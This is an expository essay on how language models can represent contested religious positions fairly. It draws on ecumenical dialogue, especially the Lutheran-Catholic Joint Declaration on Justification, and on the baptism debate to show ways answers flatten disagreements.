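# Representing contested views without flattening them: methods from ecumenical dialogue for language models

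## What it means to flatten a disagreement

On many questions, people disagree because they belong to different traditions. A tradition is a community with a continuing body of teaching and its own ways of deciding what it teaches, such as a church, a school of Islamic law or a philosophical school. When someone asks an AI system such as ChatGPT about one of these questions, the answer has to describe the disagreement. The answer flattens the disagreement if it merges distinct positions or leaves some out, so that the people who hold them no longer recognise their view. Christian churches have worked on a related problem for about a century. In official talks, they have had to write down what two churches both teach, what they teach differently, and whether the difference must keep them apart.

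Take the question whether baptism requires personal faith. Nearly all churches baptise with water, but they disagree about who may receive it. A generic answer could run like this:

> Christians have different views on this. Some churches baptise babies, while others wait until a person is old enough to decide. All of them see baptism as an important symbol of faith and belonging, and the sincerity of the commitment behind it matters most.

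The generic answer omits the Baptist reason for waiting. Baptists hold that people in the New Testament came to faith before they were baptized, and that churches should keep to this order. The confession that English Baptists adopted in 1689 restricts baptism to those who profess repentance and faith, whatever their age. Many Baptists conclude that infant baptism is not baptism at all, but the generic answer presents this claim as a preference about when to baptize.

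A Catholic would notice that the generic answer leaves out what baptism does. The *Catechism of the Catholic Church* (1992) teaches that it forgives sins, including the original sin everyone is born with, gives the person new life as a child of God and joins them to the Church. The word "symbol" covers only part of that. The Catholic Church also requires faith, though the generic answer doesn't indicate this. An adult must profess it personally, while an infant is baptized in the faith of the Church, which parents and godparents profess and the child is supposed to grow into.

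The closing remark about sincerity reflects neither Catholic nor Baptist doctrine. Catholics believe an infant's baptism is valid even if the parents are half-hearted, and Baptists believe sincerity cannot replace faith in Christ.

### Four faults, and how each differs from bias

The most obvious way to flatten a disagreement is to leave out positions. Sorting churches into those that baptise babies and those that wait, for example, leaves out several. Luther argued that God can give faith to an infant, so a Lutheran can say both that baptism calls for faith and that babies should receive it. Presbyterians and other Reformed churches baptise the children of believers because they count them as members of God's covenant, and most do not believe that the rite itself brings about new birth. Quakers and the Salvation Army do not baptise with water.

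Omission can come from bias, when a writer leaves out positions they dislike, but an answer can also leave out every position. OSV News reported on researchers who found that models rarely pointed to religion in answers about practical situations such as grief, marriage and addiction. The researchers did not read this as evidence of anti-religious bias, though they thought it fair to ask whether the behaviour was intentional. Not every answer needs every position. For example, a model can help someone plan the lunch after a christening without mentioning Luther's views. In Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), researchers argue that a model should recognise when religious resources are relevant without assuming that the user wants them.

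Merging is a different fault, because the positions are all still somewhere in the answer. "An important symbol of faith and belonging" joins a phrase that many Baptists would use to one that sounds more Catholic, and few people hold the combined position. Merging misrepresents both parties, so a check for favouritism will probably miss it. An answer should still state common ground where it exists. For example, Baptists and Catholics both teach that Christ commanded baptism, and both baptise in the name of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. But the common statement should not replace the two accounts or attribute to both parties something that only one of them teaches.

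An answer can also distinguish two positions but describe one in the other's vocabulary. Suppose it says that Catholics baptise babies before they can make a decision for Christ, and let them confirm the decision later. "Decision for Christ" is an evangelical Protestant phrase, and if baptism is defined as a decision, infant baptism can only look defective. The second half of the sentence is also misleading, because Catholics understand confirmation as a sacrament in which God strengthens the person, and not chiefly as the person's ratification of an earlier choice. Conversely, saying that Baptists withhold the sacrament from their children assumes that baptism conveys a grace the children now lack. Most Baptists call baptism an ordinance, meaning something Christ commanded, and do not think their children lose anything by waiting.

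Borrowed vocabulary is closer to bias than omission or merging is, because the words usually belong to one of the parties. They can also come from outside the dispute. An anthropologist might call baptism "a ritual that marks entry into the group." The phrase doesn't favour Baptists or Catholics, but neither group could use it to say what they believe happens in baptism.

Finally, an answer can describe every position accurately, each in its own terms, and still misstate how serious the difference is. "Churches differ on the timing of baptism" greatly understates the disagreement, as becomes clear when people move between churches. A Catholic priest who receives a Baptist into the Catholic Church will normally accept the person's existing baptism, provided the minister used water and named the Trinity. Many Baptist churches will baptise a Catholic who wants to join. They would say the person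 had never been baptised, while Catholics would say the person had, and that nobody can receive baptism twice. This difference is arguably what ecumenists, who work on relations between churches, call church-dividing, meaning serious enough to prevent full communion, in which churches fully share the sacraments and exchange ministers.

An answer can also overstate the difference. Saying that Baptists and Catholics do not regard each other as Christians would describe some members of both groups accurately but misdescribe many more. Neither error takes a side on baptism itself, because both misstate only how far apart the positions are. Either error can still suit one party better than another. For example, people who already think the whole quarrel is minor will be content to see it described as a matter of "timing".

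Bias, by contrast, means favouring one side, and some tests of language models measure only that. The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical network, sorted seven AI platforms by whether their answers broadly guided readers towards the Christian faith, guided them away from it, or treated different faiths as roughly equal. It put GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both since superseded, in the last group, which it labelled "all sides". This is a reasonable way to test for steering, but the generic answer about baptism would pass easily because it favours no side. A partisan text can also avoid flattening the view it opposes. A Baptist pamphlet, for example, can set out Catholic teaching fully, in Catholic terms, and then argue that it is wrong. A Catholic reader would object to the argument but recognise the description. Removing slant from an answer therefore does not by itself restore the positions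 that flattening removed, and measurements of models' answers have likewise found that neutral answers and plural ones are not the same.

### What a language model is, and how much it gets asked

A language model is a program that calculates, from a stretch of text, how likely each possible next fragment is. It writes by choosing a fragment, adding it to the text and calculating again. Developers train it in two main stages. First they adjust its internal numbers until it predicts well across an enormous collection of text. That collection may include Baptist sermons, papal documents and encyclopedia articles, and at this stage the model can continue a text in almost any of their voices. Then developers train it on human preferences. In the standard method, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second model learns from these judgements to score answers,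 and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that score well. They now often add automatic graders and written principles to the human judgements. The basic procedure doesn't require the person comparing two answers about baptism to be a Baptist or a Catholic, or to know what either teaches. An answer that reads smoothly and offends no one can therefore win the comparison even if neither Baptists nor Catholics would accept it as their view.

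ChatGPT receives about 70 million requests about religion a week, according to an OpenAI analysis released in autumn 2026 and described in The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026). Between September 2025 and September 2026, about 45% of these requests concerned Islam, 34% Christianity, 4% Hinduism, 2% Judaism and 1% Buddhism. Even the 1% for Buddhism comes to about 700,000 requests a week. Requests about Islam rose around Ramadan and Eid al-Adha, and those about Christianity rose around Easter.

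Religion is still a small part of what people use ChatGPT for. As of mid-2025, ChatGPT handled over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At that rate, 70 million requests a week would be about 0.4% of messages. The comparison is rough because the two counts come from different periods and one request may not equal one message.

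The topics people ask about matter more here than the number of people asking. About 22 million requests a week were about studying religious texts. About 16 million were about practices and holidays, and a similar number were about beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. Nearly half of the messages about Christianity were about Bible passages, compared with 13% about worship, sermons or church practices.

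Requests to explain a text can also involve doctrinal disputes. In Acts 16, a jailer in Philippi is baptised with his whole household. Churches that baptise infants have long argued that such households probably included small children. Baptists answer that in the same passage the household hears the message and rejoices in the jailer's new faith, which suggests people old enough to understand it. Someone who asks a model to explain the chapter may never have heard of this argument, and if the model gives only one side's reading, even in half a sentence, they may accept it as settled.

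OpenAI's figures do not show how many requests touch on a disputed point, or how good the answers were. They count by religion, so a question that divides Sunni from Shia Muslims, or Baptists from Catholics, is counted only as part of the 45% or the 34%. They also count topics rather than believers, and Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* points out that some of those asking could be trying to learn about other people's faiths. Such readers are poorly placed to notice a wrong answer. The five religions together make up 86% of the requests. The figures also leave open a more basic question, raised by Tejeda y Moreno (2026) in *OpenAI’s Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, of how OpenAI recognises and counts requests about the practices of modern Pagans and other small groups.

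OpenAI's researchers wrote that people ask ChatGPT to help them understand "how their traditions approach particular questions", and that AI is not, and should not become, "an arbiter of religious truth". These statements are compatible, but declining to arbitrate does not make it easier to explain what a tradition teaches. A model that does not take a side on baptism still has to describe what Baptists and Catholics teach, and all four faults can occur in that description.

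### Why churches needed texts that both sides could sign

Ecumenical dialogue is organised talks between separated Christian churches about what they teach and whether it must keep them apart. The modern movement took shape in the early twentieth century, and its first world conference on doctrine and church order met in Lausanne in 1927. The Catholic Church stayed officially outside until the Second Vatican Council (1962–65), then opened formal dialogues with Lutherans, Anglicans, Methodists, Baptists and others. Typically, two delegations of theologians meet over several years, compare their churches' teaching on a topic and draft a report, which the churches then judge.

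The churches could not leave this to scholars writing on their own. In the sixteenth century Catholics and Protestants had condemned one another's teaching in official documents, many of which still have authority. A historian may show that a condemnation rested on a misunderstanding, but it stands until the church itself says how it now applies. Also, if one party writes the account, the other can reply that it never taught any such thing. A jointly agreed text removes that reply, or at least makes it harder to give, because each church that signs vouches for the description of its own teaching and accepts the description of the other's. The churches also had practical reasons to seek agreement, since couples from different churches wanted to marry and receive communion together, and ministers wanted to know whether another church would recognise their ordination.

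Both churches must sign the text, which limits what their delegates can write. If it is vague enough to please everybody, members will ask what their delegates agreed to, and if one delegation gives way, its church is likely to repudiate the result. The delegates can instead state jointly what the churches hold in common and then let each church explain it in its own language, as Lutherans and Catholics did in the 1999 Joint Declaration on the Doctrine of Justification. This procedure guards against merging the two positions or describing one in the other's vocabulary, and it forces the parties to say how much the remaining difference matters.

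The comparison needs some care. Churches enter dialogue hoping to come closer together, which may incline them to find agreement, and a model answering a stranger's question has no reason to share that hope. Dialogues take years and usually involve two parties, whereas a model answers in seconds and may have to cover six positions, some with no institution that could speak for them. Nobody signs a model's answer on behalf of the views it describes, so the most one can ask is that a well-informed Baptist and a well-informed Catholic would both accept the same paragraph as a fair account of their own view and of what separates them.

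That standard is demanding, and it doesn't specify how a model should describe where traditions agree, where they differ and how deep their differences are.

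## How the Joint Declaration on Justification states agreement and difference

The *Joint Declaration on the Doctrine of Justification* (1999) comes close to meeting that standard for one doctrine. The Catholic Church and the Lutheran World Federation, a worldwide association of Lutheran churches, signed it.

Justification is the Christian word for how God puts a sinful person right with himself. Lutherans and Catholics have always believed that people need this and that Christ's death and resurrection make it possible. They disagreed about what happens to a person whom God justifies and what part the person plays.

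### What each side condemned

Martin Luther taught that God justifies people somewhat as a judge acquits a defendant. God declares the sinner righteous because of what Christ did, and the sinner receives this by faith alone, which for Luther meant trusting God's promise. The person's life then changes as a result, but that change is no part of the reason God acquits. In *The Smalcald Articles* (Concordia Publishing House edition), Luther called this teaching the "first and chief article" and wrote that Christians could surrender nothing in it, even if heaven and earth fell.

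The Catholic bishops at the Council of Trent replied in January 1547 with the *Decree on Justification*. They taught that justification is both forgiveness and inward renewal. When God forgives people, he also pours faith, hope and charity (love of God and neighbour) into them, so that they become just and are not merely counted as just. God's grace comes first and nobody earns it, but adults freely consent to it and cooperate with it. They then grow in justice through the good works they do in grace, and by those works they merit, or deserve, eternal life.

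In their first canon on justification, the bishops at the Council of Trent condemned anyone who says that people can be justified by their own works without God's grace. Lutherans taught that good works always follow true faith. People often sum up the quarrel as faith against works, but this is unfair to both sides.

Trent's decree ends with 33 canons. Each describes an opinion and declares anyone who holds it anathema, the Church's formal condemnation. Several describe something very like Luther's teaching. The Lutherans' condemnations are in the Formula of Concord of 1577, part of the *Book of Concord*, which collects the Lutheran confessions. Lutheran theologians wrote the Formula's article *The Righteousness of Faith Before God* mainly to settle a dispute among themselves. But they also rejected as an error the view that "justify" in Scripture means making people actually righteous through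 love that the Holy Spirit infuses, which is close to what Trent had defined.

### From the first talks to the signing

Official talks between the Lutheran World Federation and the Catholic Church began in the 1960s. *The Gospel and the Church* (1972), the report of their Joint Lutheran-Roman Catholic Study Commission, said that "a far-reaching consensus is developing" on justification. Catholic theologians now stressed that God's gift does not depend on human accomplishments, and Lutheran theologians no longer described justification as a purely external declaration. The report left open how far the doctrine should govern a church's other teachings, and it was not binding.

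They also described how hard it was to find wording that both traditions could accept, because one tradition had often framed the question in its own way. The delegates often had to avoid a tradition's customary terms even when discussing what those terms described. The Joint Declaration later addressed this by mostly keeping each side's terms out of the shared statements and using them in that side's own paragraphs.

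In the United States, an official dialogue group spent almost six years and 320 hours of meetings on a 24,000-word document and announced a "fundamental consensus", according to Christianity Today's *Lutherans and Catholics Reach Some Surprising Agreements* (1983). In Germany, theologians examined the sixteenth-century condemnations in a working group that the churches had set up after a papal visit in 1980, according to *Martens on the Condemnations* (2026), a book review from the 1990s that *Lutheran Quarterly* put online in 2026. The group asked whether the condemnations still divide the churches today, not who had been right at the time, and in 1986 it answered that, generally speaking, they do not. In *The study Lehrverurteilungen*, a thesis on the group's report, Olbrisch (1994) considered that result open to question. But in 1994 the United Evangelical-Lutheran Church of Germany gave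 the report a binding response, and the international commission published a further study, *Church and Justification*.

By then the two sides had produced many reports but reached no decision, so they agreed to summarise the results in a text short enough for the churches to vote on. Salt+Light Media's *Joint Declaration on the Doctrine of Justification* (2024) dates the first draft to February 1995, a revision to June 1996 and the final proposal to January 1997. The Federation's council approved the text unanimously on 16 June 1998. Nine days later the Vatican affirmed the consensus but attached a list of clarifications, so it was unclear whether both sides would mean the same thing by signing. They settled this with a short common statement and an annex, and signed in Augsburg on 31 October 1999.

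### The parts of the text

The Declaration has 44 numbered paragraphs. After a preamble and a survey of what the Bible teaches about justification, paragraphs 14 to 18 set out the shared understanding. The rest of the Declaration depends on the claim in paragraph 14 that the two sides have a consensus in the basic truths and that their differing explications are compatible with it. An explication is one tradition's account of a shared truth, in its own language and with its own emphasis. In paragraph 15 the two sides confess together that God accepts people "by grace alone, in faith in Christ's saving work", not because they have merited it. In paragraphs 16 and 17 they add that faith is itself God's gift and that people never merit the new life in any way.

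In paragraph 18, both sides call the doctrine of justification an "indispensable criterion" for the churches' teaching and practice. Lutherans give it a unique place among criteria, while Catholics see themselves as bound by several.

These shared paragraphs include "grace alone" and "Christ alone" but not Luther's phrase "faith alone." Homiletic & Pastoral Review's *Twenty-five Years After the Joint Declaration on the Doctrine of Justification* (2024), a Catholic assessment, notes that the phrase appears only in paragraph 26, as a Lutheran emphasis. Catholics can therefore sign the text without adopting the phrase, while Lutherans can still find it there. The annex later included it in a joint sentence.

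Paragraphs 19 to 39 then cover seven topics in turn. Each topic has three paragraphs, a joint confession followed by one explanation from each side.

| Topic | Both confess | Lutherans explain | Catholics explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human powerlessness | People depend completely on grace for salvation | A person can only receive justification | A person consents to it, and grace produces the consent |
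| Forgiveness and renewal | God forgives sin and also gives new life | God's acceptance does not depend on the renewal | Forgiveness always brings new life with it |
| Faith and grace | God justifies sinners by faith, and nothing they do merits it | Faith alone justifies, and renewal necessarily follows | Justifying grace brings faith, hope and love |
| The justified as sinner | Christians struggle with sin all their lives | Believers are wholly righteous in Christ and still truly sinners | Baptism takes away sin in the proper sense, but an inclination to sin remains |
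| Law and gospel | The law is no longer a way to salvation, but the commandments still hold | The law accuses everyone, so that they turn to Christ | The righteous must keep the commandments |
| Assurance of salvation | Believers can rely on God's promise | They should look only to Christ and not to themselves | Nobody may doubt God's mercy, but people may worry about their own weakness |
| Good works | Works follow justification and are its fruits | Works are signs of a righteousness that is already complete | Works help a person grow in grace, and God has promised them a reward |

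The joint confession limits what the explications can mean. On the first two topics, the Joint Declaration makes this explicit with the linking phrase "Because Catholics and Lutherans confess this together, it is true to say". A reader who reaches the Catholic sentence about cooperating with grace already knows that Catholics have confessed complete dependence on it, and has to read "cooperate" in a way that is consistent with that dependence.

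The order of the explications also varies. Catholics go first on human powerlessness and on good works, and Lutherans go first on the other five topics. The Joint Declaration does not explain the order, but it looks as though the side with more to explain usually goes first. The topics Catholics lead involve "cooperation" and "merit", the Catholic words that have alarmed Lutherans most. The topics Lutherans lead include "faith alone" and the claim that believers remain sinners, which have alarmed Catholics.

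### "They do not thereby deny"

In most of the explications, one side repeats a phrase to which the other has long objected, explains what the phrase is meant to protect, and adds what it does not mean to deny. On forgiveness and renewal, for example, Lutherans stress that God's grace is forgiving love, "the favor of God", to insist that God's acceptance of sinners does not depend on how much their lives improve. They "do not thereby deny the renewal of the Christian's life".

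Keeping the phrase reassures Lutherans, who would have reason to suspect that the delegates had conceded something if the text used only neutral vocabulary. Stating the phrase's purpose lets Catholics consider the concern behind it, which they may even share, rather than simply reject the phrase.

The denial responds to canon 11 of the Council of Trent, which condemned anyone who says that the grace by which God justifies is "only the favour of God". The bishops feared that "only" would reduce justification to forgiveness, so that God could pardon sinners and leave them unchanged. The Lutherans keep "favor" but reject "only", which is what a Catholic with canon 11 in mind would look for.

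The Catholic paragraph on the same topic likewise explains a Catholic emphasis and then answers a Lutheran concern about it. Catholics emphasise the renewal of the inner person to insist that forgiveness always brings new life. Lutherans have long taken this to mean that God accepts people partly because they have improved. In the Formula of Concord they rejected the view that Christ's righteousness and the believer's own new obedience jointly justify a person. The Catholics therefore say that they do not deny that God's gift in justification "remains independent of human cooperation".

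Denials like these are useful only if they name a conclusion that the other side fears, and the old condemnations are a good guide to those fears. Lutherans would have gained nothing by assuring Catholics that they believe in the Trinity, because no Catholic doubted it. A denial also has to be true of the tradition that makes it, or that tradition's own members will protest.

The Declaration comes even closer to a condemned phrase when it discusses human powerlessness. In canon 4 on justification, the Council of Trent condemned the opinion that the human will, when God moves it, "is merely passive". In paragraph 21 of the Declaration, Lutherans state that a person can only receive justification, adding the Latin *mere passive*, "merely passively". They mean to rule out any human contribution to justification, but they do not deny that each believer is "fully involved personally" in their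 faith.

Whether this satisfies a Catholic depends on how seriously Lutherans mean the second half. The Declaration's appendix of sources quotes a 1992 Vatican evaluation. According to that evaluation, some Lutheran teaching may stress God's sole action so heavily that a person's acceptance of grace has no essential role, and four of Trent's canons "still constitute a notable doctrinal difference" from teaching of that kind.

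The declaration does not always use this form. On law and gospel, the Lutherans state their distinction without adding a denial. On assurance, the Catholics write that they "can share the concern of the Reformers", which is warmer than a disclaimer.

The wording "we do not deny it" also has a weakness, since it commits a church to less than "we teach it". A church that does not deny a doctrine may still rarely preach it. The joint confessions partly make up for this. Both sides confess that forgiveness and renewal are "not to be separated", so Lutherans have already affirmed renewal outright before they say they do not deny it.

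### Good works and merit, line by line

The last of the seven topics is what good works count for with God, for example when a woman visits prisoners every week for thirty years.

Paragraph 37, the joint confession, begins by stating that good works "follow justification and are its fruits". This order excludes the idea that she earned God's favour by her visits, which is what Lutherans feared Catholics believed. The second sentence traces good works to the grace that the justified receive, so the visits are not simply her own achievement. The third sentence addresses a Catholic fear that people whom God has already accepted will see no reason to do good works. It states that because Christians struggle against sin all their lives, good works are also "an obligation they must fulfill". The paragraph ends with a reminder that Jesus and the apostles urged Christians to do works of love.

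The Catholic explanation follows in paragraph 38. Catholics hold that good works contribute to growth in grace, so that a believer keeps the righteousness God gave her and her communion with Christ deepens. The paragraph specifies, before the verb "contribute", that grace and the Holy Spirit make these works possible. By calling works "meritorious", Catholics mean that, according to the Bible, God promises a reward in heaven for them. They want to emphasise that people are responsible for their actions, not to contest that the works are gifts, and still less to deny that justification itself is an unmerited gift.

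This Catholic reading is older than the Joint Declaration. In chapter 16 of their decree on justification, the bishops at Trent wrote that God is so generous that he wants his own gifts to be people's merits.

In paragraph 39 the Lutherans concede that they too believe a person can preserve grace and grow in it. But they maintain that righteousness in the sense of acceptance by God "is always complete". On this view, God did not accept the woman any more fully after thirty years of visits than on the day of the first, though the effect of this righteousness in her life can grow. The Lutherans call good works the "fruits and signs" of justification and not one's own "merits", but they agree that eternal life is a reward, an unmerited one that God gives because he promised it.

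In canon 24, the bishops at Trent also condemned anyone who says that good works are "merely the fruits and signs" of justification and do not cause it to increase. According to the Declaration's appendix, German Lutherans had concluded that the canon does not apply to them if "righteousness" means something that takes effect in people, because they also believe that this can grow. They wrote that it does apply to them if the word means God's acceptance, because that is always perfect and no works can add to it. Paragraph 39 keeps these two senses apart, so Lutherans can call God's acceptance complete and still speak of growth in its effects, and Catholics can see that their own claim about growth need not contradict the Lutheran claim about completeness.

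Catholics and Lutherans still disagree about whether anyone can deserve heaven, even with God's help. In canon 32, the bishops condemned anyone who denies that justified people "truly merit" eternal life through works done in grace. Paragraph 38 of the Joint Declaration narrows the gap by putting the Catholic view in milder terms, as a promised reward. But Catholics still call the woman's visits meritorious, and Lutherans call her reward unmerited. The signatories judged that they could live with this difference and stated it in the text.

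### The same content, flattened

Here is how a generic answer might put all this:

> Lutherans and Catholics now agree that salvation is a gift from God and that good works are an important part of the Christian life. Lutherans put more emphasis on faith and Catholics on works, but both believe that the two go together and that God rewards people who do good.

Most of the generic answer is defensible clause by clause, and a reader new to the subject would probably find it clear and fair. Its worst phrase is "going together", which readers will naturally take to mean that faith and works jointly produce salvation. Lutherans condemned that view in the Formula of Concord. Catholics have also confessed, in paragraph 25, that whatever comes before or after the free gift of faith "is neither the basis of justification nor merits it". The answer therefore suggests that the two sides share a view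 of justification that neither holds.

The generic answer also omits the word "merit". A reader who later hears a priest use it won't know from this answer that Catholics regard merits themselves as gifts, and may conclude that they believe in earning heaven. Another omission is the Lutheran claim that acceptance is always complete. Lutherans who are dying and have done little good find the doctrine comforting because of that claim.

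The phrase "more emphasis" also doesn't explain why the two sides condemned each other. It leaves out each side's fears and the denials that answer them, so the sixteenth-century dispute looks like a squabble over tone. Brevity explains only part of the loss. Paragraphs 37 to 39 of the Joint Declaration take under 300 words, and a sixteen-word sentence such as "Lutherans hold that works cannot add to God's acceptance, because it is complete from the start" would restore much of what was lost.

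### Translating "faith"

Maffeis (2018), in *The Catholic and Lutheran Joint Declaration on the Doctrine of Justification*, asks how churches can agree while staying faithful to traditions whose languages took shape in arguments against each other. Part of the answer is to translate between those languages. The appendix to the Declaration quotes the German study of 1986, which proposes that Protestant talk of justification through faith corresponds to Catholic talk of justification through grace. The study adds that Protestants mean by "faith" substantially what Catholics mean by the triad "faith, hope, and love".

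The step is necessary because the two traditions define "faith" differently. In the Catholic usage of the Council of Trent, faith centres on believing what God has revealed, and a person can have it without love. The bishops at Trent taught that someone who commits a grave sin loses grace but can keep faith, and that this faith is real though not living. To a Catholic who uses the word this way, "faith alone justifies" sounds like a promise that people who believe the right things will be saved even if they love neither God nor their neighbour.

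Lutherans, by contrast, use "faith" to mean trust in God's promise, and the Formula of Concord insists that this trust "never is alone, but always has with it love and hope". Replacing the Lutheran "faith" with the Catholic "faith, hope and love" turns the disputed doctrine of justification by faith alone into the claim that God justifies people by giving them all three, which a Catholic can recognise. In paragraph 25 of the Joint Declaration, Lutherans and Catholics confess together that justifying faith "includes hope in God and love for him".

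Pope Benedict XVI took a similar approach. In a passage quoted in Homiletic & Pastoral Review, he called Luther's phrase "faith alone" true, provided that faith is not set against love.

The translation reflects what the two sides seem to agree on, that a justified person will have trust, hope and love. It is less accurate about which of these justifies. Catholic theologians teach that love gives faith its form and makes it living. The Lutheran Formula of Concord agrees that love is always present, but teaches that faith saves because it holds on to Christ, not because it begins a renewal in love.

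Paragraph 26 of the Joint Declaration states that Lutherans maintain "a distinction but not a separation" between justification and the renewal that follows from it. This keeps readers from concluding, from the translation alone, that the dispute had always been about vocabulary.

### The condemnations remain

Many accounts of the signing misstate what happened to the condemnations. Dorman (2001), in *The Joint Declaration on the Doctrine of Justification*, writes that both sides "officially lifted anathemas". According to Musée protestant's *Joint Declaration (1999)*, the agreement ended the official condemnations.

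Paragraph 41 of the Joint Declaration states that the Lutheran teaching "presented in this Declaration" does not fall under Trent's condemnations, and that the Lutheran condemnations do not apply to the Catholic teaching presented there. The canons of Trent still stand, and they would still apply to someone who taught that forgiveness leaves sinners just as they were. The Lutheran condemnations would still apply to someone who taught that people earn God's acceptance. Paragraph 42 adds that some of the condemnations "were not simply pointless" and that they remain "salutary warnings" for both churches.

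Neither side could easily have gone further. The bishops of the Second Vatican Council had expressly reaffirmed Trent's doctrinal decisions. According to Salt+Light Media, the Lutheran observer Edmund Schlink concluded in 1965 that the task was to reinterpret the old statements and explain them in their historical setting. Lutherans were not going to rewrite their confessions either, but some of their churches had less to reinterpret because they count only the Augsburg Confession and Luther's Small Catechism as binding, and neither condemns Catholics on justification.

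*What Finally To Do about the Counter Reformation Condemnations* (2026), an essay from the 1990s that *Lutheran Quarterly* put online that year, warns American Lutherans that talk of "lifting" the condemnations is misleading. It calls the formula that they no longer apply to today's dialogue partner a "diversionary tactic". The essay is right about the word "lifting", but the charge of diversion is harder to sustain against the final text, because the signatories state openly in the first paragraph that the condemnations "are still valid today".

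The signatories cleared only the account of each side's teaching "presented in this Declaration", not everything a Lutheran or Catholic theologian has written about justification. They also confined the result to that one doctrine. Paragraph 40 describes the remaining differences about justification as acceptable differences of "language, theological elaboration, and emphasis". Paragraph 43 lists matters that still need clarification, including the sacraments, ministry, authority in the church and the relation between the Word of God and church doctrine.

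The Joint Declaration qualifies even the word "church" in a footnote. It uses the word to reflect how each side understands itself, without trying to settle whether the Catholic Church and the Lutheran churches are churches in the same sense.

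## Judging how deep a difference runs

The Joint Declaration accepts differences of language, theological elaboration and emphasis in paragraph 40. It doesn't define them, but its seven topics contain examples. A difference of language disappears in translation, as when Lutherans use "faith" for roughly what Catholics call "faith, hope and love". Theological elaboration is the theory a church builds around a shared belief, such as the Catholic account of how a believer grows in grace. In a difference of emphasis, both sides share a belief but one stresses it more. For example, Lutherans repeatedly tell anxious believers to look only to Christ, and Catholics agree but put less weight on it.

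A difference of substance goes deeper, because one side affirms something that the other thinks is false, but it need not be church-dividing. Around 1600, Dominican and Jesuit theologians defended contradictory theories of how God's grace can be certain to work if people are free to refuse it. In 1607 Pope Paul V ended the hearings on the dispute without a ruling and told each side not to condemn the other. Both went on teaching in the same church.

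Conversely, churches can settle one difference and stay divided over others. Despite their 1999 agreement, Lutherans and Catholics still do not normally share communion, because they disagree about ministry and authority in the church.

### The hierarchy of truths

Dialogue theologians also ask how close a disputed doctrine lies to the centre of the faith. *Unitatis Redintegratio*, the Second Vatican Council's 1964 decree on relations with other Christians, tells Catholic theologians to remember that Catholic doctrine has a "hierarchy" of truths, because these truths "vary in their relation to the fundamental Christian faith".

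*The "Hierarchy" of Truths in a New Context* (Clifford, 2024) traces the phrase to a speech that Archbishop Andrea Pangrazio gave at the council on 25 November 1963. Pangrazio took the text almost word for word from Johannes Feiner, a theologian who had been discussing the matter with Protestant observers. The draft decree listed the elements of the church that other Christians had preserved, and Pangrazio objected that it didn't show what united them. He also classed the Trinity and Christ's redemption of humanity as truths about the goal of Christian life, and the seven sacraments and the succession of bishops as truths about the means to it.

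The biblical scholar Oscar Cullmann, one of the observers, considered the passage the most revolutionary in any of the council's drafts. For example, it would let Catholics put the primacy of the pope on a different plane from belief in Christ. But a lower rank does not make a doctrine optional. Pope Francis wrote, in a passage reprinted in Saint Mary's Press' *What Is the Hierarchy of Truths?* (2016), that Catholics must believe all revealed truths "with the same faith", although some express the heart of the gospel more directly. So papal primacy can rank well below the Trinity and still be one of the main reasons other churches are not in communion with Rome.

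Clifford found only one direct reference to the principle in papal teaching between the council and Francis, in a 1995 letter. Clifford argues that churches should use the principle more deliberately when they assess agreements, because it could help them decide how much doctrinal agreement full communion requires.

Two churches can also share a doctrine but differ on how important it is. The Vatican evaluation of 1992, quoted in the appendix to the Joint Declaration, acknowledges that justification has "a different status in the hierarchy of truth" for Lutherans and Catholics. This difference underlies paragraph 18, in which Lutherans treat the doctrine as a unique criterion and Catholics treat it as one of several.

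The ranking matters once the churches turn to another subject, such as indulgences, by which the Catholic Church remits punishment still due for sins that God has already forgiven. A Lutheran will ask whether the practice leads people to rely on anything besides God's promise, and will reject it if it does. A Catholic can ask the same question but will also consider what the church has taught about penance and the communion between living and dead Christians. They could agree on every sentence about justification and still reach opposite conclusions about indulgences.

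*Responses of the Catholic Church to the Joint Declaration*, the official reply issued by the Pontifical Council for Promoting Christian Unity in June 1998, raised the ranking as a difficulty. It said the message of justification has to be "organically integrated" into a more basic criterion, the church's confession of one God in three persons. In the *Annex to the Common Statement with the World Lutheran Federation* (1999), the two sides agreed that no teaching may contradict the doctrine of justification, but that the doctrine has its meaning within the confession of the Trinity. This kept justification as a test for other teachings, as Lutherans wanted, within the wider framework Catholics wanted. The two sides did not settle whether any other doctrine is also such a test.

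### What has to be compatible with what

The signatories set out the logic of their agreement in paragraph 14. Call the joint confession C, the Lutheran explication L and the Catholic explication K, and call two statements compatible if both could be true at once. The signatories claim that:

1. both churches affirm C;
2. L is compatible with C;
3. K is compatible with C.

L and K can each fit the shared statement and still contradict each other. Suppose two witnesses agree that a man came home in the evening, but one says he came at seven and the other says nine. Both times fit the shared statement, but at least one witness is wrong. The test also gets easier to pass as the shared statement gets vaguer. If the witnesses had agreed only that the man came home at some point, almost anything they added would pass.

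The method may include a fourth condition, that L is compatible with K, depending on how one reads paragraph 40. The signatories write there that the two explications are "in their difference open to one another", which could mean that both can be true, or only that neither side has ended the discussion. The Vatican officials read it in the first sense and disagreed, writing that some of the differences "concern aspects of substance" and so are not all mutually compatible.

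At particular points, the signatories do check L against K. When Lutherans write that they do not deny the renewal of the Christian's life, they declare L compatible with one thing that Catholics teach. Clearing a teaching of an old condemnation is a similar check. Catholics hold that the claims the bishops at Trent condemned are false, so a Lutheran teaching is cleared if it could be true while the condemned claim is false. But these checks cover only the sentences that somebody thought to raise, so they cannot show that all of L is compatible with all of K.

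Lutherans and Catholics in Finland later made the fourth condition explicit. Palmi (2021), in *Erot sovittava yksimielisyys*, a thesis on their 2017 report about the church, the Eucharist and ministry, describes their two-part method. The delegates first state their agreement and add each church's emphases. Then they ask whether the traditional differences still cancel each other out, and accept them as legitimate if they do not. Palmi compares this with the theologian André Birmelé's analysis of the Joint Declaration, which does not list the second part as a separate step. Palmi concludes that the Declaration's drafters did this checking implicitly almost throughout. Birmelé also finds two levels of agreement in the Declaration, a general one and one for each topic, so each explication has to fit more than one C.

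This leaves three ways to understand a pair of explications that the churches have accepted:

- **The same claim in other words.** L and K differ only in vocabulary, and a good translation would show it.
- **Different but compatible claims.** L and K say different things, and both can be true. The Second Vatican Council took this view of many differences between Eastern and Western theology, which it called "mutually complementary rather than conflicting".
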